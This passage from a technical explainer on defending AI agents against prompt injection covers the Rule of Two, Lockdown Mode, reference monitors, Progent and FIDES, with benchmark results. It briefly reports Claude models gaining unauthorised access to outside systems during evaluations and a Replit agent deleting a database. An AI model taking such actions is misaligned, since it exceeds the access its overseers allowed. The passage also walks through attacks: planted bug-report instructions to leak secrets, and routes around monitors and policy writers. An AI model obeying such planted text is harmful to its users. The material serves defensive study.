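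The rule can also defeat the agent's purpose. An agent that has read a stranger's bug report must not fix the bug, because strangers are not allowed to change the code. David C gives the example of an assistant that reads email from random outsiders. Such an assistant should have no access to privileged tools, but many people want an assistant that reads their email and then acts on it.

Software also has to track who wrote each passage. If a colleague forwards a stranger's email, treating the whole message as the colleague's gives the stranger too much privilege. Preventing this requires labels that stay with the data. Privileges also do not account for reputation. A stranger may be allowed to post a misleading comment, but readers are more likely to believe it if the project's official agent posts it.

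### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a less restrictive rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

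"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. The rule extends what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, in which private data, untrusted content and external communication together let an attacker steal data. Meta's version also covers other harmful actions.

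Meta illustrates each permitted pair with a hypothetical agent. The last column below lists limitations that Meta acknowledges and others that follow from the designs.

| Properties kept | Example | How the design limits the third property | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent visits only addresses from trusted sources | The user confirms without reading, or the assistant's advice is false |
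| A and C | Research assistant that browses and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's login sessions | The agent sends spam or leaks private details from the user's request |
| B and C | Coding agent with access to production systems | A filter admits only data from trusted authors | The agent makes a mistake, or an attacker takes over a trusted author's account |

An agent can change pairs during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with A and C so that it can browse the internet, then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because the untrusted text is still in the context.

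Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) largely praised the rule but objected that untrusted input and the ability to change state can cause harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only systems that do not matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on someone correctly judging which systems are sensitive.

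Fogel said that research had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. An instruction planted in the job candidate's CV would be such an attack if the model could read confidential hiring records but could not send anything or change any file. Fogel called the trifecta and the Rule of Two helpful heuristics but warned that neither is a complete defence.

Meta does not present the rule as a guarantee of safety, though the objection is a strong one against anyone who does. Meta says the rule is meant to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, and that it does not cover misinformation, spam or the agent's own mistakes. The last exclusion matters because an agent with B and C can destroy a database without any input from an attacker, as the Replit deletion showed.

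Meta's claim that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of risks is harder to defend. It holds when software blocks the third property, as with a browser that has no login sessions. When a person can approve the third property, the limit is only as reliable as that person's attention, and Meta mentions users who blindly confirm warnings.

Counting properties per session creates another gap. Suppose an agent with A and C saves a note to its long-term memory, and a later session with B and C loads it. If the note contains an attacker's instruction, the later session has all three properties, although a reviewer who looked at the sessions separately would count only two in each.

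### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for business customers in February that gives up some functions to limit what the model can reach. It is meant to stop a prompt injection from sending a user's data to an attacker. OpenAI extended the setting to personal accounts in June.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI has already stored. On the live web, an injected instruction could make the model send private data to an attacker's server by including it in the address of a page it requests. With cached browsing, the request never leaves OpenAI's controlled network. Caching also means that search results may be out of date or missing.

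OpenAI disables some features entirely because it cannot give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them. Users lose Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, and Deep Research, which compiles long reports from online sources. ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, and code it writes in its Canvas editor cannot reach the network. It also cannot display images in ordinary answers, which closes the kind of channel Microsoft had to block.

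OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, states that the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", and names enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. This is compatible with the word "deterministic". Software can reliably switch off live browsing, which prevents leaks through live browsing, but data may still leak in other ways.

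Apps give attackers their largest opening in ChatGPT workspaces that organisations manage themselves. Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable apps there, so administrators choose which to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing any action by an untrusted app, and against letting even a trusted app write data where a malicious person might see the result. Reading through a trusted app carries less risk of leaking data directly, but it gives the model private data that an attacker might extract by another route.

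Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access or ChatGPT's memory, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat. An injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users.

OpenAI's browser, Atlas, offers a narrower limit in its logged-out mode, where the agent acts without the user's credentials, so websites treat it as an anonymous visitor. Willison praises this mode but worries about the logged-in alternative, because users have to judge for themselves which sites and tasks are safe.

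### An isolation claim is a claim about configuration

The proof at the start of this section assumes that T contains every action the software can carry out. In a real product, T depends on firewall rules, account permissions and installed tools, and people can get these wrong or change them. A diagram with no line between the agent and the internet shows what the designers intended, but a misconfigured firewall could still let the agent connect.

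Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during evaluations that Anthropic wrongly believed had no internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* lists verifying isolation before every evaluation as one measure, and reports that Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Blocking by default makes omissions less dangerous because a connection that nobody thought about stays closed.

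Under Replit's older database system, copying an app also copied the connection details for the original's database. The two apps and their published versions then shared one database, even if their owners assumed they were separate. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost a year after Masad promised to separate development from production.

Checking a configuration differs from testing a model. A reviewer can read the firewall rules, list the agent's credentials and try to connect to a forbidden address from inside the environment. A failed connection shows only that one route is blocked, so the reviewer needs to read the rules as well as run the test. The results of both are valid only until someone changes the configuration.

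Even a correct configuration has to leave the agent with the access it needs. Fogel described attacks in which lists of permitted commands made exploitation easier, because they already included the commands the attacker needed. The maintenance agent needs permission to write to the documentation folder, and an attacker can try to misuse that permission through a hostile bug report. Removing it would make the agent useless, so preventing the misuse requires checking each write against rules.

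## Checking each action before it runs

A reference monitor checks every security-relevant action, including the maintenance agent's writes, before it happens. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, set three requirements for such a monitor. It must always be invoked, so that no action takes effect without passing through it. It must be tamper-proof, so that the program it controls cannot alter it or its rules. And it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

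*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses these requirements as a checklist for agent defences. Real products can fail any of them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that users can install as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its external tools. The proxy needs no changes to the agent, but calls to the agent's built-in tools bypass it and run unchecked. A line in the system prompt such as "always ask before deleting" is not tamper-proof. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that it is not equivalent to an approval gate in software, because the model can ignore it and injected text can override it.

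### A tool call, step by step

A short policy for the maintenance agent might read:

```
forbid  read_file(path)         when path is inside /repo/config
allow   read_report(id)
allow   read_file(path)         when path is inside /repo
allow   write_file(path, text)  when path is inside /repo/docs
allow   post_comment(id, text)  when id = report_in_progress
refuse everything else
```

Suppose a stranger's bug report persuades the model to replace the project's release script, and the model outputs `write_file("/repo/docs/../build/release.sh", ...)`. The monitor then does the following:

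1. It reads the output as a function name and a list of arguments, and refuses anything it cannot read.
2. It works out which file the path refers to. Two dots mean "go up one folder", so the real target is `/repo/build/release.sh`.
3. It looks for a "forbid" rule that matches the call and finds none.
4. It looks for an "allow" rule. The only one for `write_file` requires a path inside `/repo/docs`, so it does not match.
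5. It refuses the call and returns an error message, and the model can carry on with its task.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. A monitor that compared only the beginning of the path would have allowed this write. The surrounding software also has to supply the value of `report_in_progress`, since an attacker who controls the model could make it supply any number.

The last line makes the policy default-deny, so the developers don't have to think of every harmful call in advance. A new tool can't run until someone writes a rule that allows it.

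If every write passes through the monitor, the path check is correct and nobody alters the rules, the agent will not write any file outside the documentation folder, whatever the bug report contains and however the model responds to it.

### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out the limits of a mechanism that monitors a program as it runs and stops it before a forbidden step. Such a mechanism can base its decisions only on the steps so far, so it can enforce a property only if every violation happens at a definite step and no later step can undo it. Computer scientists call these safety properties. An example is "The agent writes no file outside the documentation folder."

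A monitor that checks each action before it runs cannot enforce the rule "the agent fixes the bug." However long the agent has failed, it might still succeed, so the monitor can't detect a violation at any step, and stopping the agent would only leave the bug in place. The monitor can't enforce "the agent's comments are accurate" either. A false comment does appear at a definite step, but the monitor would need an accuracy test it could run on the text, and nobody has written one. A monitor that refuses every call satisfies every rule that only forbids certain steps, so a guarantee of this sort always needs a separate measurement of how much work the agent still gets done.

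A monitor can also remember earlier steps. Suppose the developers drop the "forbid" rule because the agent has to document the configuration files. A rule over the history can still stop the agent from reading a secret and then posting it in a comment:

```
forbid  post_comment  after any read_file inside /repo/config
```

The rule is crude because it also blocks comments unrelated to the secret. Labels that stay attached to data as it moves allow more precise rules.

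Muruaga builds a system around such combinations and proves that no prohibited outcome can occur, provided someone has listed every dangerous combination. The test inserts the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate call, as though every injection had worked. On AgentDojo, attacks that steal data succeeded 75 to 100 per cent of the time without the system, depending on the domain, and never with it. The success rate fell from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for attacks that manipulate something, and from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for destructive ones. Task completion fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the settings. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, but the test method is a good one for reviewers to copy, because the model's own resistance to attacks cannot inflate the monitor's results.

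### Progent

An assistant that handles any request a user types needs a different policy for each task. Nobody can write them all by hand, so Progent has a language model write them. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, much like the rules above. Ordinary code checks "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

Shi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The instructions are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy-writing model proposes new rules for reading mail and sending Slack messages. Later the agent looks up the user's Slack name, "alice", and the model proposes to allow Slack messages only to "alice". One of the recent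 emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows sending email, so the monitor blocks the forwarding call.

The policy-writing model reads untrusted text, which an attacker might use to make it add a rule that allows sending email. To guard against this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to check whether a proposed policy would allow any tool call that the current one refuses. If it would, the change is an expansion and needs approval, so the set of permitted calls cannot grow without approval. Any other change is treated as a narrowing and takes effect automatically.

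With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark, ASB. But in these tests the software automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user. The proof about shrinking permissions therefore guaranteed nothing here, and the low rates measure how well GPT-4o writes policies. When GPT-4o wrote the policy before the agent had read any untrusted text and never updated it, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5 per cent.

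The AgentDojo benchmark suits this kind of defence. According to *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way. The paper also notes that benchmark attacks usually need a tool quite different from the one the user's task needs, which makes them easy to block. An attack that changed a payment from $100 to $1,000 would be harder to block because it would use the same tool as the user's task.

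### The June 2026 test

Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups and repeated the whole study three times. The adaptive attack was a single hand-written template that presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, so that the policy-writing model would add a rule for it.

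| AgentDojo tasks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

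A reader might take the 4.2 per cent as the rate at which the monitor fails. It need not have failed at all. Two different conditions are involved:

```
perfect enforcement:  calls that run ⊆ calls the policy allows
attack impossible:    no call the policy allows achieves the attacker's goal
```

The monitor's code can ensure that every action follows the policy, but whether that stops an attack depends on what the policy says. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the policy allows `send_money` to any recipient, the monitor will correctly let through a payment to the attacker. In ASB, Shi and colleagues traced most of the remaining successful attacks to attack tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The model had therefore written rules that allowed them. Handwritten policies reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero.

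The fall from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent is real but is weak evidence of how the defence would fare against a determined attacker. The adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the stock one, at 2.6 per cent against 4.2. An attacker could simply choose the stock attack, so the 2.6 per cent figure is not an estimate of what an adaptive attacker can achieve. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant for the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. They did not test an optimised attack like the 800-query search that beat Meta-SecAlign, or an attack confined to calls the policy already allows, which a monitor by design cannot stop.

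No attack on the office tasks succeeded even without Progent, so those tasks provide no evidence of whether it prevents attacks. On the messaging tasks, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with Progent as without, so part of the security gain may come from the agent doing less. The result is clearest on the banking tasks, where successful attacks fell tenfold and the agent completed no fewer tasks. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The study has not been peer reviewed, and its authors work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent-security tools on the same principle. They say the result is consistent with monitors being harder to beat than detectors but does not establish it.

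### When the policy does not fit the setting

A benchmark from October 2026 points the other way. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested agents that work through a command line, where the agent's only tool runs one shell command per turn. The agents fixed bugs, set up software and organised files while reading material that contained planted instructions. The researchers adapted two system-level controls to this setting. One followed Progent. The other borrowed from CaMeL the principle of deriving the policy from the user's request alone and never changing it afterwards. Each control faced 200 combinations of task and attack per model:

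| Model | Attack success, no defence | CaMeL-style control | Progent adaptation | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 25.5% |
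| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – |

None of the reductions could be distinguished from chance, and the only clear change was the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model's undefended rate may be misleadingly low because a spending limit cut short many of its runs in the main benchmark. Meta-SecAlign, the fine-tuned model, did better. Attacks on its 8-billion-parameter version succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25.8 per cent for the Llama model it came from. For the 70-billion version, the rates were 7.8 and 29.6 per cent. However, INFUSE's attacks are fixed texts, and Meta-SecAlign had done just as well in a static test before an adaptive search succeeded against it 96 per cent of the time.

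Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL. This limit matters because Progent's rules were designed for tools with names and separate arguments, such as `send_slack_msg(to, body)`, while a shell command is closer to a small program. The Progent adaptation broke each command into parts and compared them with a list of permitted ones, but a rule that allows `python fix.py` allows whatever `fix.py` contains.

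The attacks in this part of the benchmark would also be hard to exclude with rules about commands. One is a request to lower a version number in the project's manifest, and another is a request to add `set +e` to a build script so that the build continues after an error. An agent used to repair builds has to edit those files, so its policy must either allow the attacker's edit or block the user's work. The table suggests that the Progent adaptation often allowed attacks and also blocked users' work.

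The scoring may understate what the controls achieved. A language model judged each run and counted it as compromised if the agent adopted the attacker's goal, even partially. The human annotators who checked the judge were explicitly told to include unsuccessful attempts. If the agent tried to upload a private key and the control blocked the command, the judge could still have recorded a compromise. A score based on attempts favours fine-tuning, which changes the commands the model proposes, over a monitor, which changes which commands run. It also doesn't measure how many harmful commands ran, which is what matters to a product's owner.

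Even where the tools do have separate arguments, the choice of policy can matter more than the software that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo with the same enforcement system, FORGE, and a filter that limits the agent to tools chosen for the task. With no attack present, the agent completed 83.7 per cent of tasks with the filter alone, 62.5 per cent when the filter was combined with a policy that has rules for individual actions and arguments, and 33.2 per cent when it was combined with a policy based on information-flow labels.

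### When a model writes the policy

A model that writes the policy can easily become part of the trusted computing base. For example, the required property might be that the agent sends money only to people the user meant to pay. If the model writes a rule that allows payments to anyone, the monitor will enforce that rule deterministically and the property will still fail. Narisetty and colleagues say that a model-written policy strains Anderson's third requirement, since nobody can verify in advance what the model will write.

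Progent's solver takes the model out of the trusted computing base for one property, that permissions never grow without approval. An attacker could still exploit a change that narrows permissions. In the Slack example, the approved expansion let the agent message anyone until it had looked up the user's name. If planted text had led the policy writer to treat "eve" as the user's Slack name, it could have restricted messages to "eve". The old policy already allowed those messages, so the change would count as a narrowing and take effect automatically. The attacker would have gained no new permission but would now be the only permitted recipient.

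Handwritten rules give stronger protection. Progent lets an organisation add "generic" policies, which the monitor checks before the model's. If a generic rule forbids a call, nothing the model writes can allow it. If the generic policies don't mention a call, the algorithm applies the model's policy, which may allow it. The algorithm therefore does not support Shi and colleagues' claim that the agent can never make a call outside the set that the generic policy allows. An organisation that wants a firm limit has to write explicit prohibitions.

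### Asking a person to approve

Progent sends policy expansions to an approver, and many other products ask the user before a risky action. When a person reviewed Progent's first policy and every expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few questions to answer.

That experiment shows what careful review can do, but not how carefully a busy person will review. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, but they don't measure it. The nearest thing to evidence is Progent's automatic-approval setting, which imitates a user who has stopped reading. The rate of 1.0 per cent in that setting is only weak reassurance, because few AgentDojo tasks need an expansion and the benchmark therefore hardly tests what happens when approval matters.

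Like a model, a person who approves requests has a tendency to block harmful ones but can't guarantee it. If a tired user wrongly approves one in 20 harmful requests, and an attacker can trigger 20 of them, the chance that at least one is approved is about 64 per cent, assuming independent decisions. Fatigue increases the risk further, because users pay less attention to each additional request.

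An approver who reads every word of a request may still approve a harmful action. Xiang and colleagues describe a bug report with a "reproduction" section that tells the agent to download a script and run it. The step looks relevant to the task, but the script may steal passwords, and nothing in the request shows what the script does. Human developers fall for the same trick when they follow instructions they find online.

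### Where models may take part

Xiang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, argue in their position paper that fixed rules, with no model involved in security decisions, fail for general-purpose agents. Their example is CaMeL's rule that the recipient of a payment made with AgentDojo's `send_money` tool must come from the user's own request. If the user writes "please pay the bill" and the account details are in the emailed bill, the rule blocks a legitimate payment. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a planted web page can inflate the amount, and the rule allows the payment because it constrains only the recipient.

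Writing a separate policy for each task does not fully solve this. An agent investigating a crash may need, halfway through, a log file that nobody had anticipated. Someone or something has to decide whether the user's task justifies access to it, and Xiang and colleagues doubt that rules written in code can cover such decisions in general. They conclude that models have to take part at some point, under two restrictions. The model should receive only short, structured descriptions, not the raw text of web pages, emails or tool results, and it should answer only a narrow question, such as whether one proposed change to the policy fits the task. They criticise Progent because its policy writer reads tool results in full.

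One proposal has the model write checks for tool responses during the task. To find a company's fourth-quarter revenue on a web page, the model would write a small program that accepts only a number from the relevant cell of a table. Ordinary code then runs the program on the page and ignores any instructions in the surrounding paragraphs. An attacker who controls the page could still put a false number in the cell.

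Xiang and colleagues accept that no complete formal guarantee is possible when a model takes part in the decision. They aim to make easy attacks fail and the rest harder. They report no experiments, so how much it helps to restrict the judge's view is still an open question. The restriction should make the judge harder to persuade, since an attacker has less room to argue in a short field than in a whole document. But the attacker may still choose what goes in the field. If the maintenance agent asks to install a package that a bug report recommended, the judge sees the package's name and where it came from, and a malicious package can have an ordinary name.

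## Tracking where data came from

The maintenance agent's monitor has to track where data came from to block only the comments that could leak a configuration file. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, works out labels for anything derived from it, and checks those labels before an action runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that applies this decades-old technique to AI agents.

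### Labels and how they combine

An information-flow label in FIDES has two parts. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality part is "public" or "secret". The maintainer's request is trusted and public, a stranger's bug report is untrusted and public, and a private configuration file is trusted and secret.

Data derived from several sources takes the more restrictive value of each part. The operation is called a join, written ⊔:

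```
(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)
```

A summary of the bug report and the configuration file is therefore both untrusted and secret. The four labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a single least restrictive label that covers both. "Trusted, public" is at the bottom and "untrusted, secret" is at the top. "Trusted, secret" and "untrusted, public" are in between, and neither ranks above the other because each is more restrictive in one part.

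A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read the data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers email for a user called Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has sent a question. After reading both emails, the agent drafts a reply. The permitted readers are those who could read both sources:

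```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

The agent is therefore not allowed to send the reply to Marco on its own. The label prevents this leak even though nobody has attacked the system.

### The planning loop

FIDES wraps these labels around the usual agent loop:

1. The software adds each new message to the conversation and joins the message's label to the conversation's label.
2. It sends the conversation to the model and gives the model's reply the label of everything the model received.
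3. If the reply requests a tool call, a reference monitor checks the labels against the policy before the call runs.
4. If the call runs, its result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read.

Step 2 keeps the model out of the trusted computing base. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced the output, so the software assumes they all did. The label depends only on the input, even if an attacker controls every word the model writes.

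Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if it is labeled trusted. The second lets data out only if everyone who can see the destination is allowed to read that data. The second policy alone does not stop prompt injection, but it limits what an injection can leak. With the first policy alone, the agent can still send a secret to a new reader, but only when untrusted text did not influence the decision.

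This simple version of the loop quickly becomes too strict. Once the maintenance agent reads a bug report, the whole conversation is untrusted. If writing files counts as consequential, the agent can no longer fix the bug.

### Hiding text from the model that plans

FIDES can keep untrusted text out of the conversation. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name as an argument in a tool call, and ordinary code substitutes the contents just before the call runs.

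The idea comes from Willison's Dual LLM pattern of April 2023, in which a privileged model plans and calls tools but leaves all reading of untrusted text to a quarantined model that has no tools. FIDES hides only the data that would raise the conversation's label, so its planning model can still read trusted parts of a result.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest three emails, to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The planning model can request these calls:

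```
read_emails(number = 3)                        → #emails
query_llm("Summarise these", input = #emails)  → #summary
send_message(to = colleague, message = #summary)
```

The user's request alone determines which calls are made and who receives the message. An instruction hidden in an email may make the summary false or empty, but it cannot add a call or redirect the message.

Other tasks require the planning model to learn something from the hidden text. For example, the user may want a calendar event only if one of the emails contains a meeting request. In the FIDES design, the planning model can query the quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, and then read that answer. The software restricts the output to that type and records the type in the label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries one bit of information, while rejecting an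 untrusted paragraph.

### Explicit secrecy, and the leaks it permits

According to Costa and colleagues, this kind of tracking can enforce a combination of safety properties, whose violations happen at a definite step, and a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. To state explicit secrecy, let d1 and d2 be two versions of all the data the tools can reach, such as files and accounts. Let g be the combined effect on that data of the sequence of calls the agent made. The property is:

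```
if  d1 and d2 look the same to an outsider,
then  g(d1) and g(d2) look the same to an outsider
```

In other words, if the sequence of calls stays the same, changing a secret changes nothing that an outsider can see.

The argument is by induction over the steps of a run. If nothing with a public label contains a secret before a step, the same is true after it. This is because a tool's result gets a label at least as restrictive as those of everything it came from, so data derived from a secret also counts as secret, and the policy check stops that data from reaching a public destination. The argument holds only if the starting labels are correct and the list of what each tool can read and write is complete. Costa and colleagues define the property and prove a supporting lemma, but they do not give a full proof that their loop enforces it.

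Their definition also covers fewer leaks than their mechanism catches. It treats the conversation as a fixed part of the program, so a secret that the model copies from the conversation into a comment would count as a constant and not violate the property. The labels still catch this copy because the model's reply inherits the conversation's secret label.

The agent's choices can still leak information despite the definition and the labels. Suppose the maintenance agent has a tool called `close_demo`, which takes no arguments and shuts the project's public demonstration site. The maintainer asks it to close the site if the private configuration file shows that payments are in test mode. The agent reads the file and closes the site. Anyone on the internet can see that the site has closed, and the closure depended on what was in the private file.

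The agent has copied nothing from the file, and the call has no argument for the confidentiality policy to check. Closing the site has the same visible effect whatever the file contains, so explicit secrecy holds. But an outsider who knows about the maintainer's request learns from the closure that payments are in test mode. The agent's choice is a covert channel that leaks one bit each time.

A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out this leak as well. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because an agent that had read any secret could hardly use a tool with public effects afterwards. Explicit secrecy also does not cover side channels such as the timing of calls.

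Untrusted data can influence a choice in the same way. In the calendar example, an attacker's email can make the quarantined model answer "yes" when nobody wants a meeting. The agent then creates an event with details the attacker wrote. The policy limits the attacker's influence on the plan to one bit, which determines whether the agent creates the event.

### What the AgentDojo results establish

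The 2025 paper tests FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have since replaced. The attack runs below used GPT-4o. The basic planner is an ordinary agent loop with labels but no variables. The completion rates come from runs without attacks and are simple averages of the paper's figures for the four groups of tasks.

| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
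|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% | 61% |

The policy checks account for the results with zero successful attacks, since the basic planner also let none through when the checks were on. With the checks off, FIDES did about as well as a simple defence that asks the model to discard unnecessary tools at the start. That defence let through 20 attacks. Without the checks, the planning model in FIDES could still reveal the contents of a variable and then obey instructions in them.

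The variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. The paper also reports that FIDES with o1 loses only 6.3 per cent of task completion compared with the basic planner, but this was measured with the checks off in both. With the checks on, FIDES completed 61 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for the undefended agent.

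Some of that loss comes from the policy working as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a bill or letter and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or read untrusted data it did not need.

The paper's claim that FIDES stops all the attacks in the benchmark means that no attack broke the policy, although some achieved the attacker's goal. AgentDojo's automatic scorer recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on, and more against the simpler planners. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases and reclassified them all. In some, the scorer had counted a call that the policy had blocked. In others, the attacker achieved the benchmark's goal through an action that the policy permitted, such as sending a Slack message that contained no links and only information its readers could already see. Some attacks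 only changed the wording of an answer, for example by adding praise for a tourist attraction.

The labels in the test were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A product's developers have to decide which fields are untrusted before they know where an attacker will write.

All the attacks used one fixed template, but this matters less here than it would for a trained defence. The label does not depend on an attack's wording, so rewording the attack cannot make the software allow a forbidden call. An adaptive attacker would gain more by looking for harmful actions that the policy allows or for data with the wrong label, and the experiment did not test either.

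### The malicious bug report, step by step

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The post's example agent is much like the maintenance agent. A stranger files a bug report about a failed build on macOS, with a realistic error message. A paragraph below the error message, disguised as a system message, claims that the user is a maintainer and has authorised access to the project's secrets. It tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys, and to post the contents as a public comment.

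The developers give the four tools these labels and rules:

| Tool | Label on the output | Rule before the call |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Untrusted, public | May run in an untrusted context |
| `read_file` | Trusted, private | None declared |
| `post_comment` | None declared | Refuse if the context is more confidential than public |
| `write_file` | None declared | Refuse if the context is untrusted |

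The context label combines the labels of everything the model has read during the run. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent calls `read_issue`. The report and the false system message arrive together, and the context becomes untrusted and public.
2. The model reads the whole text, because the example switches off the automatic hiding of untrusted data.
3. Suppose the attack fools the model, which calls `read_file(".env")`. The call runs, and the context becomes untrusted and private.
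4. The model calls `post_comment` with the passwords in the text. The context is private and the tool accepts only public contexts, so the software stops the call before it runs.
5. If the attacker had asked for a change to a build file instead, the software would have stopped `write_file` because the context was untrusted.

With automatic hiding on (the default), the planning model would see only a variable name at step 2. A quarantined model could summarise the report, but any tool call it wrote would be just text that no software runs.

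The example also turns on a setting that replaces each refusal with a request for human approval, so a careless approver could still publish the passwords. To get a guarantee, the developers have to turn this setting off so that a violation blocks the call.

### What the comment rule covers

The post's introduction describes a broader rule than the one in its code. According to the introduction, FIDES refuses to call `post_comment` while any untrusted content is in scope. In the code, `post_comment` has only a confidentiality limit, and the setting that refuses untrusted contexts is on `write_file`.

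Microsoft's documentation and its later article on information-flow control both treat these as two separate checks, which is consistent with the code. The article describes a policy that stops an agent from posting publicly when its context is both untrusted and private, but lets the agent finish on its own when it works only with public data.

On balance, the documentation suggests that only the confidentiality limit blocks the comment. It does list tools that may run even in an untrusted context, which could mean that other tools are blocked there. But `read_file` is not on the list, and in the documentation's walkthrough it runs after the agent has read the hostile report. A team can check its own version by having the agent read a hostile report and then try to post a comment without opening any private file.

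On the narrower reading, a stranger can still misuse the agent's comments. Suppose the stranger uses the bug report to tell the agent to announce that everyone should install a package that contains malware. The agent has read nothing private, so its context is untrusted and public, and `post_comment` runs. The malicious advice then appears under the project's official account.

The policy guarantees that a comment will not contain data the agent read from a source labelled private, but it does not stop strangers from influencing what the agent posts. The developers could prevent this by making `post_comment` refuse untrusted contexts too, but then the agent could not reply to a bug report after reading it.

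### When a label is missing or wrong

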